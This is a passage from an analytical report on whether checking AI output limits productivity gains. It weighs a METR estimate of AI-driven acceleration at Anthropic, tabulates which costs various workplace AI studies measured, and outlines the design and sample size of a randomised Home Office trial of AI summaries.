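The strongest evidence against a general limit comes from AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

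This measure is closer to final output than a count of code changes, because it tracks how quickly the finished models improve. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. To protect confidential information, Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

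Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. When a researcher changes a model, automatic tests can show within hours whether it now solves more problems. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that checking must hold back all work, but it fits the narrower claim that checking holds back work without such tests, including prose summaries. For summaries, Frey's argument is still plausible, at least where people check as much as they should.

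### What a claim about summaries should report

The table shows which costs the main studies counted. "In part" means that a study would have captured only some of the cost.

| Study | What it measured | Checking time | Repairs | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office pilot | Self-reported minutes | Officials' time, but not specialists' | Not reported | In part, through a sample of decisions |
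| Business and Trade diaries | Self-reported minutes | Minutes not recorded separately | In part, through unused output | No |
| Work and Pensions survey | Self-reported minutes | Only if people included it | Only if people included them | No |
| Business and Trade observed tasks | Timed tasks and graded quality | During the task | During the task | In part, through grading |
| Australian regulator's trial | Graded quality | No | No | In part, through grading |
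| Noy and Zhang's writing tasks | Timed tasks and graded quality | During the task | During the task | In part, through grading |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues' consultants | Timed tasks and graded quality | During the task | During the task | Yes, on the case with a right answer |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support agents | Problems solved per hour | During the chat | During the chat | In part, if the problem stayed unsolved |
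| METR's first trial of developers | Time to finish real tasks | Developers' time, but not reviewers' | Yes | No, though strict standards limited them |
| Chen and Stratton's companies | Activity and finished work | In part, through delays | In part, through delays | No |
| Demirer and colleagues' programmers | Activity and releases | In part, through delays | In part, through delays | No |

None of these studies measured every term in the net-gain formula. A sound claim that summaries save time would have to report at least the following:

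- who the readers were, and how much they already knew about the subject
- what they would have done without the summary, including whether they would have read the sources at all
- the minutes that everyone involved spent on prompting, reading, checking and repairs
- how many material errors remained, including omissions, when an expert compared the summaries with the sources
- what those errors led people to do, and what that cost
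- which model wrote the summaries, and how many summaries nobody used

The Home Office could measure most of this. It could provide summaries for a randomly chosen half of its cases and record how long officials and specialists spend on every case. Other officials could then review decisions from both groups using only the full transcripts, without knowing which decisions had involved a summary.

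Such a study would need many more cases than the pilot. If 10% of decisions were faulty without summaries and 12% with them, the Home Office would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The pilot had 334 cases with summaries and 95 without, enough to estimate a difference in minutes but far too few to detect that increase in faulty decisions. According to Illingworth, the Home Office handles about 17,500 cases a month, so it would have enough for a larger study.
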